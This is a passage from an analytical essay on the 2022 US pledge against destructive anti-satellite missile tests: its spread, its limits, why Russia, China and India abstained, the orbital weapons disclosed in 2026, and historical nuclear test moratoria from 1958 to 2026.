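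| Destroying a satellite with a missile in wartime | No | No known case |

The pledge therefore covers very little of what countries have done to develop these weapons. The Arms Control Association counted 80 anti-satellite tests between 1959 and 2022. Only five, including the 2008 shootdown, destroyed a satellite with a missile.

The five tests that the pledge would have banned produced roughly 5,900 tracked pieces of debris, including 285 from the American test of 1985. That is about 86% of all the debris catalogued from anti-satellite tests. The pledge is therefore very well suited to preventing debris, but it does little to limit weapons.

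### How the pledge spread

Canada was the first country to follow the United States, in May 2022. Maryse Ducharme, a space adviser in Canada's defence department, later explained why the pledge covered this kind of test: "It is simple to recognize. It is easy to attribute" (SpaceNews, 2023). New Zealand, Japan and Germany also joined before Britain did on 3 October. South Korea followed a day later, bringing the total to seven, according to The National.

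The governments that joined wrote their own versions of the pledge. Britain promised "not to destructively test" direct-ascent missiles, while South Korea used almost the same words as the United States and mentioned the American announcement. The differences so far are small, and all of these countries gave up the same kind of test.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 77/41 by 155 votes to 9 on 7 December 2022, but the resolution had only a modest effect on the number of pledges at first. Six months later, only 13 countries had made one, most recently Italy in April 2023.

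The Secure World Foundation's *November 2023 Newsletter* (2023) gives a total of 37 on 20 October, so 24 countries had joined in about four months. That looks more like a group of allies acting together than two dozen separate decisions. The latest total in the foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023), a page that it keeps updating, is 38 as of November 2024, so only one more country had joined in just over a year. If the pledge were heading for the sort of cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink describe, the rate should have risen as more countries joined.

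The United States is still the only one of the 38 countries in the pledge to have shown that it can destroy a satellite with a missile. But some of the other 37 could probably build such a weapon if they wanted one, so they also gave something up by joining.

Countries usually develop anti-satellite missiles through missile defence programmes. The rockets, sensors and guidance are largely the same, and hitting a satellite can be easier than hitting a warhead, since a satellite follows a predictable path and doesn't release decoys. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* gives the rule of thumb that a missile can typically lift its payload about half as high as it can carry it across the Earth. A missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres could therefore threaten satellites at an altitude of about 1,000 kilometres.

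Panda and Silverstein named France, Israel and Japan as partners with the technology and expertise to develop an anti-satellite missile quickly, and urged Washington to approach them first. Japan pledged within six months. The promise closes off a real option for such a country, though there is no sign that Japan planned to use it.

### Why 155 votes produced 38 pledges

At least about 117 countries voted for the resolution but have not made the pledge. Audrey Schaffer, then director of space policy at the US National Security Council, said in June 2023 that the vote showed a strong base of support, but that a real norm needed "a critical mass of nations to actually make the commitment", according to SpaceNews.

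The South Korean explanation, that governments need time to review the domestic effects, would have been more convincing if the number of pledges had kept rising. A simpler explanation is that most of these countries have no missile that could reach a satellite and no plan to build one, so a pledge would not change what they do. Voting yes takes little effort and puts them on record against debris. To make a national pledge, officials have to draft it, clear it with the defence ministry and find an occasion to announce it.

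Some governments may also have wanted to avoid taking sides. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, by two specialists from the Secure World Foundation, says that most developing countries had tended to agree with Russia and China that weapons placed in space were the main danger. Many voted for the American resolution without changing that view. In 2025 the General Assembly voted by 123 to 52, with 5 abstentions, for Russia's resolution on not being the first to place weapons in space, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. Since 155 of the UN's 193 members had voted for the American resolution, at least 85 must have supported both.

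Russia's pledge has the same gap, with 123 countries voting for it but only 37 making it. This suggests that the gap exists more because voting for restraint is easier than promising it than because of anything specific to the American pledge.

### Why Russia, China and India stayed out

Russia and China have long argued that weapons stationed in space pose the greatest threat, and they have proposed a treaty to ban them. The treaty's title also refers to the "Use of Force Against Outer Space Objects", which seems to cover firing a missile at a satellite. But Panda and Silverstein note that neither country accepts that ground-launched missiles are space weapons.

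Russia's foreign ministry also declared that the debris from the Cosmos 1408 test posed no threat, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That claim is hard to reconcile with the space station's manoeuvre seven months later, even though most of the debris has since burned up.

A better objection is that the pledge is too narrow. At UN talks in July 2026, some delegations argued that a ban on testing would not cover the development, deployment and use of anti-satellite missiles, or weapons based in space. This matters to Russia and China because the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and both countries fear that interceptors in space could weaken their nuclear deterrents. The US Navy has already destroyed one satellite with a ship-based interceptor, which required a software change to three missiles. The Secure World Foundation observes that no adversary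 can verify whether the United States has made the same change to others.

Moscow or Beijing can therefore see the pledge as a US promise to stop doing something it has already shown it can do, while keeping the weapons. Mark Mozena of the satellite company Planet acknowledged this criticism at the June 2023 conference and suggested that a binding ban on all debris-creating weapons would answer it. The Federation of American Scientists gives the critics some support, arguing that Washington "almost certainly" would not have made the pledge if it had not been confident that it could disrupt enemy satellites.

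But the same reasoning applies to Russia and China. Both have destroyed a satellite, and the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) says that the weapon China tested in 2007 has evolved into an operational system. Under the pledge, both could still practise against ballistic missiles or empty points in space. They would give up roughly as little as the United States did, so the loss of testing can't be their whole reason for staying out.

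Countries that haven't joined may be partly reluctant to endorse an American initiative. The White House fact sheet named the Russian and Chinese tests and called such tests "reckless and irresponsible", but left out the Indian test and both American shootdowns. The Federation of American Scientists argues that such selective blame deepens the divisions at the UN, and recommends that any proposal name every country that has carried out a test. The pledge also served American diplomacy. According to the Stimson Center account, Washington had spent years voting against Russian and Chinese proposals without offering an alternative. In December 2022, however, Russia and China were on the losing side of a major UN vote on space.

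The United States responds to the criticism that the pledge is too narrow mainly by pointing out that compliance can be verified. In April 2022 the State Department's arms control bureau called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", as Kimball reports. This is a strong point, because Russia warned aircraft before its 2021 test about the areas where parts of a Nudol missile usually fall, and the United States could count the pieces of the satellite afterwards.

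A ban on all anti-satellite missile tests would be much harder to check. In July 2014 the State Department accused China of a "non-destructive test of a missile designed to destroy satellites". China replied that it had been testing missile defence. The two kinds of test can look nearly identical, so outsiders may be unable to tell who is right unless a satellite is destroyed. The pledge is easy to check because it covers only destructive tests, though Russia and China could complain that this is too narrow. It sets the kind of simple, all-or-nothing limit that Schelling recommended.

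India is the most puzzling of the three. Its interest in these weapons began with protecting its own satellites. The Secure World Foundation's *Indian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) quotes Krishnaswamy Kasturirangan, a former head of the Indian space agency, who said in 2009 that India had spent a huge sum on its satellites and that it had become "necessary to protect them from adversaries". After the 2019 test, Indian officials called it a one-time demonstration and said they still opposed the weaponisation of space, according to the Secure World Foundation. The defence ministry said that the test had achieved all its goals and that it had no need for another, de Selding reported in *Indian government details preparation & conduct of anti-satellite strike*.

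A government that holds those views could make the American pledge without changing its plans, but India abstained. Saying that it has no need for another test leaves India free to test again if circumstances change, for instance if it builds a new missile or if China conducts a test. Keeping that option would be a sensible reason to stay out while China does, but this is a guess, because Indian officials did not give that reason in those statements. Panda and Silverstein recommended that Washington try separately to persuade India, which had already agreed with the United States, Japan and Australia to consult on norms for space. Of the three capable states outside the pledge, India still looks like the easiest to persuade.

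### Russia's pledge not to be first

Russia had started its own campaign long before, announcing on 5 October 2004 that it would not be the first to place weapons in outer space and calling on other countries with the potential to operate there to do the same. It was worried about the weaponisation of space generally and about American missile defences in orbit in particular. *The History of PAROS* (2025), from VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, explains that the promise went beyond existing law, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans only weapons of mass destruction from orbit.

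This pledge has spread about as widely as the American one but far more slowly, taking 21 years to reach 37 countries, while the American pledge took 18 months. Opposition has also grown. When the General Assembly first endorsed the idea in 2014, 126 states voted in favour, 4 voted against and 46 abstained. In 2025, 123 still voted in favour, but 52 voted against and only 5 abstained, so most of the earlier abstainers had evidently decided to oppose it.

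The main objection to the pledge is that nobody can verify it, a complaint Washington has also made about the Russian and Chinese draft treaty. To verify a promise about weapons in space, outsiders would have to know what counts as a weapon and what each satellite can do. In March 2026 a Chinese company launched a satellite with a flexible robotic arm to practise servicing and refuelling other satellites and removing debris. An arm that can grab a broken satellite could presumably grab a working one too, so whether the satellite is a weapon depends largely on what its owner intends.

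Russia's history makes the promise harder to believe. The Soviet Union put over a dozen weapons into orbit while testing its co-orbital system from 1963 to 1982, so in one sense Moscow had already been the first to place weapons there. The Secure World Foundation also cites evidence that Russia may have tested more weapons of this kind in 2017, 2019 and 2021, after making the promise. Whether Russia broke it is uncertain, partly because the promise is hard to verify.

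Another weakness is the word "first". Unlike the unilateral American pledge, a promise not to be first to place weapons in orbit leaves a state free to follow as soon as another does so. CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the United States acknowledged it was operating weapons there. Read literally, Russia's promise no longer restrained it from that point, but Russia did not treat the pledge as finished. In November 2026 the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance that Russia leads, reaffirmed its members' commitment not to place weapons in space first and urged other countries to join them, according to Sputnik's *集安组织成员国坚守承诺 不首先在太空部署武器* (2026).

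## Whether the anti-satellite pledge has changed what states do

No country appears to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since Russia did so in November 2021. Russia's test is the latest in the Federation of American Scientists' August 2026 essay on the subject, and a later one would be very hard to hide because several countries and companies track debris. All 38 countries in the pledge therefore appear to have kept it, but it is much harder to tell whether any country would have tested without it.

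### Why a few quiet years prove little

Of the 38 countries that have made the pledge, 37 had never carried out a destructive anti-satellite test, so it is unsurprising that they haven't started. The United States destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008, more than 22 years apart, so a gap of under five years since April 2022 would be expected even without the pledge.

Russia, China and India have not made the pledge, so the American pledge could have influenced them only indirectly, by making a test more embarrassing. China had also changed its behaviour long before the American pledge in 2022. After destroying a satellite in 2007, it kept testing anti-satellite missiles but did not destroy another.

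Even at the faster rate of 2007 to 2021, a period this long without a shootdown would not be unusual. If shootdowns occur at random, at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). The table applies this formula to the roughly 4.6 years between the pledge and early December 2026.

| Period used for the rate | Shootdowns a year | Chance of none in 4.6 years | Year when that chance would reach 5% |
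|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2021 (four shootdowns) | 0.27 | 29% | About 2033 |
| 1985–2021 (five shootdowns) | 0.14 | 53% | About 2044 |

The years without a destructive test are slight evidence that the pledge worked. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the pledge halved the rate of such tests and that it had no effect. A gap this long is 1.9 times as likely if the pledge halved the rate as if it had no effect, using the higher rate, and 1.4 times as likely using the lower one. That person should then raise the chance that the pledge worked from 50% to between 58% and 65%.

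Even that is generous, because anything else that discouraged testing after 2022 would produce the same record. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell counts about 16,810 working satellites today, according to ABC News' *Lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026). With so many in orbit, debris from a test would threaten more satellites, including the tester's own. The longest gap in testing on record, from 1985 to 2007, also came without any pledge like the American one.

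### What a destructive test is worth to a military

Governments may be holding back from anti-satellite missile tests simply because the tests aren't very useful. The Federation of American Scientists argues this in an essay. Although its title uses the phrase "score low" for the tests' military benefits, the essay contains no scoring and no new data. It compares the technology of anti-satellite missiles with that of missile defence, then considers what a government would gain by destroying a satellite.

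The Federation's main technical argument is that a government can find out whether its weapon works without a destructive test. It can practise on ballistic missiles, which are harder to hit, and run simulations. Its rivals can already learn about its interceptors from military parades, open-source research and wartime use, so they would learn little from a destructive test.

The drawbacks, however, are serious, because debris can damage satellites that the tester's own conventional forces and its allies need, and everyone will know who caused it. The Federation adds that a test makes a poor threat, because it can't put pressure on one enemy without harming many bystanders.

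If this is right, the United States gave up something it had little use for. That would make the pledge easier to explain but less likely to have changed anything. Supporters have made a similar point in its defence. At an event recorded in CSIS's *Tracking Developments in Counterspace Weapons*, one said "We're not disarming" and denied that the pledge would put the United States at a disadvantage.

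The argument that rivals already know what a state can do is less convincing for a newcomer. Before March 2019 nobody could be sure that India could hit a satellite, and its missile had failed in flight a month earlier. This shows why India needed to test the missile, though a launch at an imaginary target would have exposed the same fault.

The argument also applies mainly to low orbits. The Federation notes that most early-warning satellites spend all or most of their time near an altitude of 36,000 kilometres, beyond the reach of almost every missile-defence system. A government that built a missile to attack them couldn't rely on ordinary missile-defence tests to show that it worked.

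A Pentagon planner might object that it is hard to trust a weapon that nobody can test destructively. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, an October 2026 essay that favours putting the pledge into law, raises this point and adds that a later president might regret the promise if Moscow or Beijing did something unexpected.

An occasional destructive test wouldn't solve the planner's problem that untested weapons fail. A missile that works only half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single test. To be 95% confident that a missile works at least nine times out of ten, a military would need 29 successes in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. No country could destroy 29 satellites without wrecking the orbits it wanted to use. A military therefore has to get most of its confidence from tests that leave satellites intact, which the pledge allows. Hitting a real satellite might still reveal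 a problem that a simulated target doesn't, such as a sensor that locks on to the wrong part.

### The American ban of 1985

An earlier pledge had a clearer effect. In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, as long as other countries, including the United States, also refrained. The promise limited a real capability, because the Soviet Union had a working co-orbital weapon and had tested it as recently as June 1982.

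President Ronald Reagan's administration did not match Moscow's promise to stop testing anti-satellite weapons. On 13 September 1985, an American F-15 fighter fired a missile that destroyed an old US research satellite. Moscow had warned that such a test would release it from its promise, but it did not resume testing.

In 1985, according to the Lowy Institute, Congress barred tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow held off. It withheld money for them in the defence budget unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had carried out one of its own. Reagan threatened in 1986 to veto a bill that kept the ban, but Congress renewed it anyway.

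The Air Force could still fire the missile as long as it didn't aim at an object in orbit, and in 1986 it twice used the heat of a star as a target. In 1988 the Pentagon cancelled the missile, and the ban lapsed soon afterwards. Rising costs and technical trouble contributed to the decision, so it can't be attributed to the ban alone.

This is still much better evidence of changed behaviour than anything since 2022. The Reagan administration had a weapon and wanted to test it again, but could not. The Soviet promise did not persuade Reagan, but it let his opponents in Congress argue that the United States could safely stop while the Soviet Union did. The ban followed Schelling's version of restraint, in which one side holds back only while the other does too, and it had the force of law, unlike a president's promise.

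Nobody has done the same for the 2022 pledge. On 8 December 2022, a day after the UN vote, Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Ted Lieu introduced resolutions supporting it. The resolutions would not have bound a president even if passed, and they lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. The Lowy Institute searched the records of the next two Congresses and found no bill that would make the pledge binding.

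The Lowy essay considers three explanations for why the US pledge has not been made law: the Pentagon wants freedom to act, Congress forgot, or the White House prefers a promise it can drop. It finds no Pentagon statement on such a law and concludes that the record fits the last two explanations equally well.

A simpler difference is that in 1985 Congress faced a president who was testing a weapon and wanted to continue. In 2022 the White House had already promised to stop, so supporters of a ban had no planned test to campaign against. The pledge may therefore have made a law seem less urgent, even though a law would last longer.

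### What Washington has said since 2025

Without a law, the pledge depends on each administration's willingness to keep it. The Trump administration has said little or nothing about it, even when a comment would have been natural.

In testimony to a House committee in May 2025, a Pentagon official mentioned Russia's debris-making test and then warned against "unworkable and disingenuous treaties or standards that constrain our freedom of action", the Lowy Institute reports. The warning could cover the American pledge, which is a standard that constrains testing, but the official may have meant only the Russian and Chinese proposals.

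That October, in a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States (2025) called for non-binding measures to reduce the risk of miscalculation "without constraining innovation and freedom to operate in outer space". It dismissed Russia's resolution on not being the first to place weapons in space as "unverifiable" and "hypocritical". The statement did not mention the American pledge.

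In July 2026 an American delegate told a UN working group on preventing an arms race in space that the United States preferred voluntary rules. According to the Lowy Institute, the delegate called the Outer Space Treaty "essential and sufficient", rejected bans on technologies as unworkable, and listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour without mentioning the anti-satellite pledge in any of them.

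The omission is odd, because the pledge is the sort of measure the delegate was recommending. It is voluntary, restricts an action rather than a technology, and is easy to check. Its absence from both UN statements suggests that the administration does not want to promote it, though one short speech alone could have left it out by accident. Officials may see it as a Biden policy or want to keep their options open.

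There are no reports that the administration has withdrawn the pledge. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (October 2026) described the 2022 commitment without suggesting that it had ended. Washington appears to have neither reaffirmed nor revoked it. Other governments can't tell from this whether the United States would notify them before conducting a test.

That uncertainty matters more because of Golden Dome, President Donald Trump's missile-defence programme. The programme is meant to put hundreds or even thousands of interceptors in orbit. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to improve ground- and ship-based interceptors too, including the SM-3, the type of missile that destroyed the American satellite in 2008.

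Golden Dome does not break the pledge. The United States can still test the SM-3 against ballistic missiles, and an interceptor already in orbit is not a direct-ascent weapon, even if it hits a satellite. But Golden Dome gives the military many more weapons that could destroy a satellite, which makes a promise not to conduct one kind of test less reassuring to Russia and China.

### The weapons disclosed in 2026

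On 14 September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that American forces had "on-orbit space control weapons" to protect them from hostile action. It was the first time the United States had acknowledged having weapons in space. The next day General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said the weapons could defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association takes this to mean the weapons might disable foreign satellites that were helping an enemy, as well as protect American ones.

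Meink did not say whether the weapons work by collision, jamming or some other means. Having them in orbit does not break the 2022 pledge, and it would break the Outer Space Treaty only if they were weapons of mass destruction.

China responded to the US acknowledgement of orbital arms by telling the United States to stop preparing for war in space (CNA, *China urges US to 'stop preparing for war in outer space'*, 2026). Russia's foreign ministry said the announcement ignored the possible consequences of a conflict (The Straits Times, *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences*, 2026).

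Then, on 1 December, Reuters reported that China had tested its own space weapon in low orbit in late October. A Pentagon official confirmed that the department was "aware of China's recent space weapon test" and said that China was developing weapons that threatened American security. The official's statement, quoted in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026), did not specify the type of weapon or whether it had left debris.

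Those details come from anonymous sources. One told Reuters the weapon belonged to a system that could attack satellites with a missile or projectile. Two said the test had not created a debris field dangerous to other spacecraft, according to The Straits Times' *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026).

Three days later Reuters published a fuller account, which also appeared as *China tests space-based weapon to intercept Earth-launched missile, alarms US* (2026). Three sources said a satellite called Shiyan-33, about the size of a large car, had fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth. Reuters could not establish whether the projectile hit. The sources said American officials also saw the system as a danger to satellites, because a weapon that can intercept a missile might be able to hit a spacecraft.

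Outside evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it. Independent observers found that Shiyan-33's path lined up with a reported missile launch from Taiyuan, in northern China, on 31 October. Commercial images show steerable thrusters on the satellite. Trevithick (2026), in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, sees no clear sign of a launcher in those images but notes that an interceptor in space need not look like an ordinary missile.

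The Chinese government has neither confirmed nor clearly denied the test. Its embassy in Washington said it was not aware of any test and would not say whether China has weapons in space. RBC-Ukraine reported that a foreign ministry spokeswoman also avoided the question on 2 December. According to China Military Online's *China opposes baseless hype of so-called China space threat* (2026), a defence ministry spokesman objected on 8 December to "baseless hype of the so-called China space threat" and repeated that China opposes putting weapons in space.

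Even if China had made the same pledge as the United States, this test would not have broken it, because the weapon started in orbit, and so was not direct-ascent, and its target was a missile rather than a satellite. The Federation of American Scientists has suggested extending the pledge to every test that creates debris, including tests of weapons in orbit. If the sources are right about the debris, the October test might have been allowed under that rule too. A successful interception could break it, because a projectile fired from a satellite is already moving at orbital speed and some of its fragments might stay in orbit.

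### Whether competition moved to other weapons

These disclosures could suggest that the pledge shifted the arms race into orbit, because governments that can't destroy satellites from the ground might put more effort into weapons stationed there. The Secure World Foundation's 2026 survey of 13 countries developing ways to attack or interfere with satellites gives this idea some support. It reports growing interest in "bodyguard" satellites, which can manoeuvre close to other spacecraft. It also found that countries at war are using only non-destructive methods, such as jamming.

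But much of this work began before April 2022. According to ABC News, it emerged in 2021 that China had tested a satellite with a robotic arm that could grab and move another spacecraft. The Soviet Union had tested weapons in orbit decades earlier, and Washington had already accused Russia of firing a projectile from a satellite. The American weapons are harder to date because Meink did not say when they were launched.

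The idea also holds only if the pledge put pressure on the countries that supposedly changed course. Russia and China never joined it, and they remain free to destroy satellites from the ground. The United States joined, but it had not destroyed a satellite in the previous fourteen years, so it had no regular programme of destructive tests to replace. It is building orbital interceptors to shoot down ballistic missiles, a goal it also pursued in the 1980s.

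China doesn't seem to have given up ground-launched anti-satellite missiles either. The Secure World Foundation notes reports that it may have a new direct-ascent interceptor. If the pledge had pushed China towards weapons in orbit, one would expect it to be losing interest in ground-launched ones.

Jamming and close approaches would have attracted governments even if Harris had not announced the pledge. A military can switch a jammer off, a satellite that approaches another can pass for an inspection or repair craft, and neither method needs to leave debris.

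## Nuclear test moratoria from 1958 to 2026

Nuclear tests used to be routine, unlike missile tests that destroy satellites. The United States carried out 1,054 between 1945 and 1992, about 22 a year, and the Soviet Union carried out 715, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP. Russia has announced no tests since the Soviet Union's last one in 1990, and the United States has announced none since 1992. The change is clear, but it is harder to work out how much of it came from pledges.

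Several earlier pauses failed before one lasted. The table gives the number of tests around each attempt.

| Period | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 109 | 50 | Britain 12 |
| 1959–60 (three-power pause) | 0 | 0 | France 3 |
| 1961–62 | 106 | 138 | Britain 2, France 3 |
| 1986 (Soviet moratorium) | 14 | 0 | France 8, Britain 1 |
| 1987 | 14 | 23 | France 8, Britain 1, China 1 |
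| 1993–96 | 0 | 0 | China 7, France 6 |
| Since 1997 | 0 announced | 0 announced | India 2, Pakistan 2, North Korea 6 |

Published tallies differ by one or two for some years. These figures treat simultaneous explosions in India and Pakistan as single tests.

### The pause of 1958–61

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to start one, so the US government treated the announcement as propaganda and went ahead with its tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn.

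In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to begin in Geneva, provided that the Soviet Union also stopped testing. Britain made a matching offer. All three then hurried to test before the deadline. The United States tested 77 times that year, more than twice as often as in any earlier year. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said these tests freed the United States from its promise, but he kept to it, and none of the three tested again for almost three years.

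The pledges weakened well before the pause ended. In December 1959 Eisenhower let the American pledge expire, saying that the United States was free to test but would give notice first. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his country would not test unless the West did. France, which had made no pledge, tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested two days later. In October it set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, equal to about 50 million tonnes of TNT. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks of the first Soviet test and atmospheric tests in April 1962.

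The Soviet test series was so large that engineers had almost certainly been preparing it during the pause. Other governments got two days' warning. A pledge without a notice period allows this kind of sudden return to testing, and American officials remembered the episode for years.

The 1958–61 pause stopped tests that both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to carry out, and no one can show the same for the anti-satellite pledge. But some of those tests were only delayed. The two countries together averaged about 80 tests a year in 1957–58 and about 61 a year from 1959 to 1962, a period that includes both the pause and the rush of testing that followed.

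### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

President John F. Kennedy announced on 10 June 1963 that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. That condition makes his pledge closer to Schelling's matched restraint than to a unilateral pledge. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed by 25 July on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It entered into force on 10 October.

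The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these months "the Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 article. He saw them as a partial trial of the idea behind Osgood's GRIT, that small gestures can reduce hostility enough for serious negotiations to succeed. The Soviet press printed Kennedy's speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. At the UN, each side dropped an objection to something the other wanted. They agreed on a hotline on 20 June, and a sale of American wheat followed in the autumn. Etzioni noted that the steps carried little military risk and that the process slowed before reaching harder issues.

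The order of events weakens his reading. Khrushchev had agreed to hold the talks in Moscow before Kennedy spoke, and Kennedy announced them in the same speech as the pledge, so the pledge can't have caused the talks. In August 1962, Washington and London had already proposed a ban that exempted underground tests. Negotiations on a complete ban had stalled mainly over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory, and exempting underground tests removed that obstacle.

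Both leaders had other reasons to settle. They had come close to war over Cuba in October 1962, and Moscow's alliance with China was breaking down. Kennedy was also giving up little, since the two countries had carried out 175 tests in 1962 and finished their atmospheric series.

Etzioni's best evidence that Kennedy's pledge had an effect is that Khrushchev publicly accepted a partial test ban on 2 July 1963, after rejecting one the year before. Kennedy's speech may have made that easier, but so much else changed around the same time that this single case can't show whether the pledge mattered.

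The treaty made the restraint on atmospheric tests permanent for the three countries that signed it in Moscow. France and China did not join, and France did not announce an end to its atmospheric tests until 1974. The superpowers moved their testing underground, and in 1974 they signed another treaty, which limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons (a kiloton equals 1,000 tonnes of TNT). SWP reports that this treaty did not enter into force until 1990, and that each country carried out about 300 more underground tests in the meantime.

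### Gorbachev's moratorium of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev came closer to following Osgood's advice. He stopped all Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The moratorium was to last until the end of the year, but Gorbachev extended it several times even though the United States kept testing. The first American test of 1987 led him to give it up, and the Soviet Union tested again on 26 February.

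Ronald Reagan's administration said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones. It suspected that Moscow had hurried through its tests before stopping, as all three powers had done in 1958, and it doubted that anyone could verify a ban. The Soviet military lost more than a year and a half of testing while the Americans continued. To signal restraint, Moscow gave up much more than Kennedy had, but it still did not persuade Reagan.

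The moratorium did lead to progress on verification. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Sceptics had long assumed Moscow would never allow this. That August the US House of Representatives voted to ban most American tests as long as the Soviet Union did the same, but it dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October.

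Gorbachev therefore changed the debate in Congress without changing what the president did, much as Andropov's anti-satellite promise had. This time, Congress did not write limits on testing into law until 1992, after the Cold War had ended.

### How the pauses of 1991–92 became near-universal

A protest movement in Kazakhstan had already disrupted Soviet testing when the republic closed its test site in August 1991. That October Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium, which Russia renewed after the Soviet Union broke up. President François Mitterrand suspended French tests in April 1992.

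That autumn, Congress followed with a law that imposed a nine-month pause, allowed up to 15 more tests and banned testing from the end of September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. President George H. W. Bush objected to the provision but signed the spending bill that contained it. SWP notes that his successor, Bill Clinton, chose not to carry out any of the 15 tests. Britain also had to stop because it used the American test site in Nevada.

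China did not join the pause and tested in October 1993. Clinton had warned in July that he might respond to another country's test by asking Congress to approve American ones, but he didn't resume testing. If the halt had depended on strict tit-for-tat, it would have ended then. China's test was easier for Clinton to ignore because the country had carried out so few that one more did little to threaten the American lead.

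France was the first country to abandon its pause. In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced eight more tests in French Polynesia, saying they would supply the last data France needed before it could do without testing. Rioters burned part of the airport in Tahiti, Australia and New Zealand recalled their ambassadors, and consumers in several countries boycotted French wine. Chirac stopped in January 1996, after six tests.

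The protests made testing more damaging for France but did not stop it from starting. It is also unclear how much they contributed to the cancellation of the two tests, because Chirac said France had what it needed. He had promised from the start to sign a test-ban treaty, which negotiators were already working on in Geneva. China took the same approach, testing until 29 July 1996 and announcing a moratorium that began the next day.

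The coming treaty therefore probably encouraged both countries to test while they still could, as the October 1958 deadline had. But it also gave them a deadline for stopping, which the American, Russian and French pauses of 1991–92 had not given China.

### A treaty that has never entered into force

The General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size, in September 1996. The treaty has 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the association's director, Daryl Kimball. Tonga became the latest country to ratify it on 7 July 2026, as its delegate told the UN (United Nations, *General Assembly*, 2026). That brought the number of ratifications to 179.

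The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't enter into force until 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it, and nine ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified the treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) reports that Russian officials said this was to "maintain parity" with the United States. Russia said it would still not test unless the United States did.

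Even so, the treaty supports the pledges. It gives states a common rule in place of separately worded promises, and its signatories have paid for a monitoring network run by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. Under the general law of treaties, a country that has signed but not ratified must not defeat the treaty's purpose, which a nuclear explosion plainly would.

That duty ends once a signatory makes clear that it does not intend to join. In November 2025 the United States told the UN that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification". The duty probably still applies because of the word "currently", but Washington could end it by stating clearly that it does not intend to ratify.

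The 1992 US ban on nuclear testing was to lapse if any other country tested after September 1996, and India did so in 1998. On a plain reading, US law has not forbidden an American test for 28 years, though every president since then has refrained. SWP suggests that the recent accusations against China and Russia could give Washington a legal justification for testing under the 1992 law, but on this reading it does not need one.

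### Pledges by India, Pakistan and North Korea

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed with its own tests on 28 and 30 May. Both announced moratoria within weeks. In February 1999 they agreed in Lahore that each would keep to its own moratorium unless extraordinary events put its supreme interests at risk. They have fought several times since, including in May 2025, but neither has tested again.

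India's and Pakistan's pledges have lasted longer than the three-power pause of 1958, with far less support. Neither country has signed the test-ban treaty. Each can expect the other to respond to a test with a test of its own, as Pakistan did in 1998. India has had a further reason not to test since 2008, when the main nuclear exporters agreed to trade with it after it reaffirmed its moratorium.

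North Korea's pledge lasted less than two years. In April 2018 Kim Jong Un said his country would stop nuclear tests and launches of intercontinental missiles, and the next month it blew up tunnels at its test site in front of foreign journalists. At the end of 2019 he said he no longer felt bound, complaining of American sanctions and military exercises. North Korea resumed long-range missile launches in 2022, but it has not conducted a nuclear test since September 2017.

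North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon in the almost seven years since Kim dropped its moratorium, which weakens the case that the moratorium prevented tests in 2018 and 2019. Chinese pressure may explain the restraint, or North Korea may have learned what it most wanted to know from its six earlier tests.

### What seismometers can detect

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake is usually a slip along a fault. The two produce different mixtures of seismic waves, which analysts thousands of kilometres away can use to tell a large explosion from an earthquake and locate it. The CTBTO's network also detects sound in the air and oceans and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

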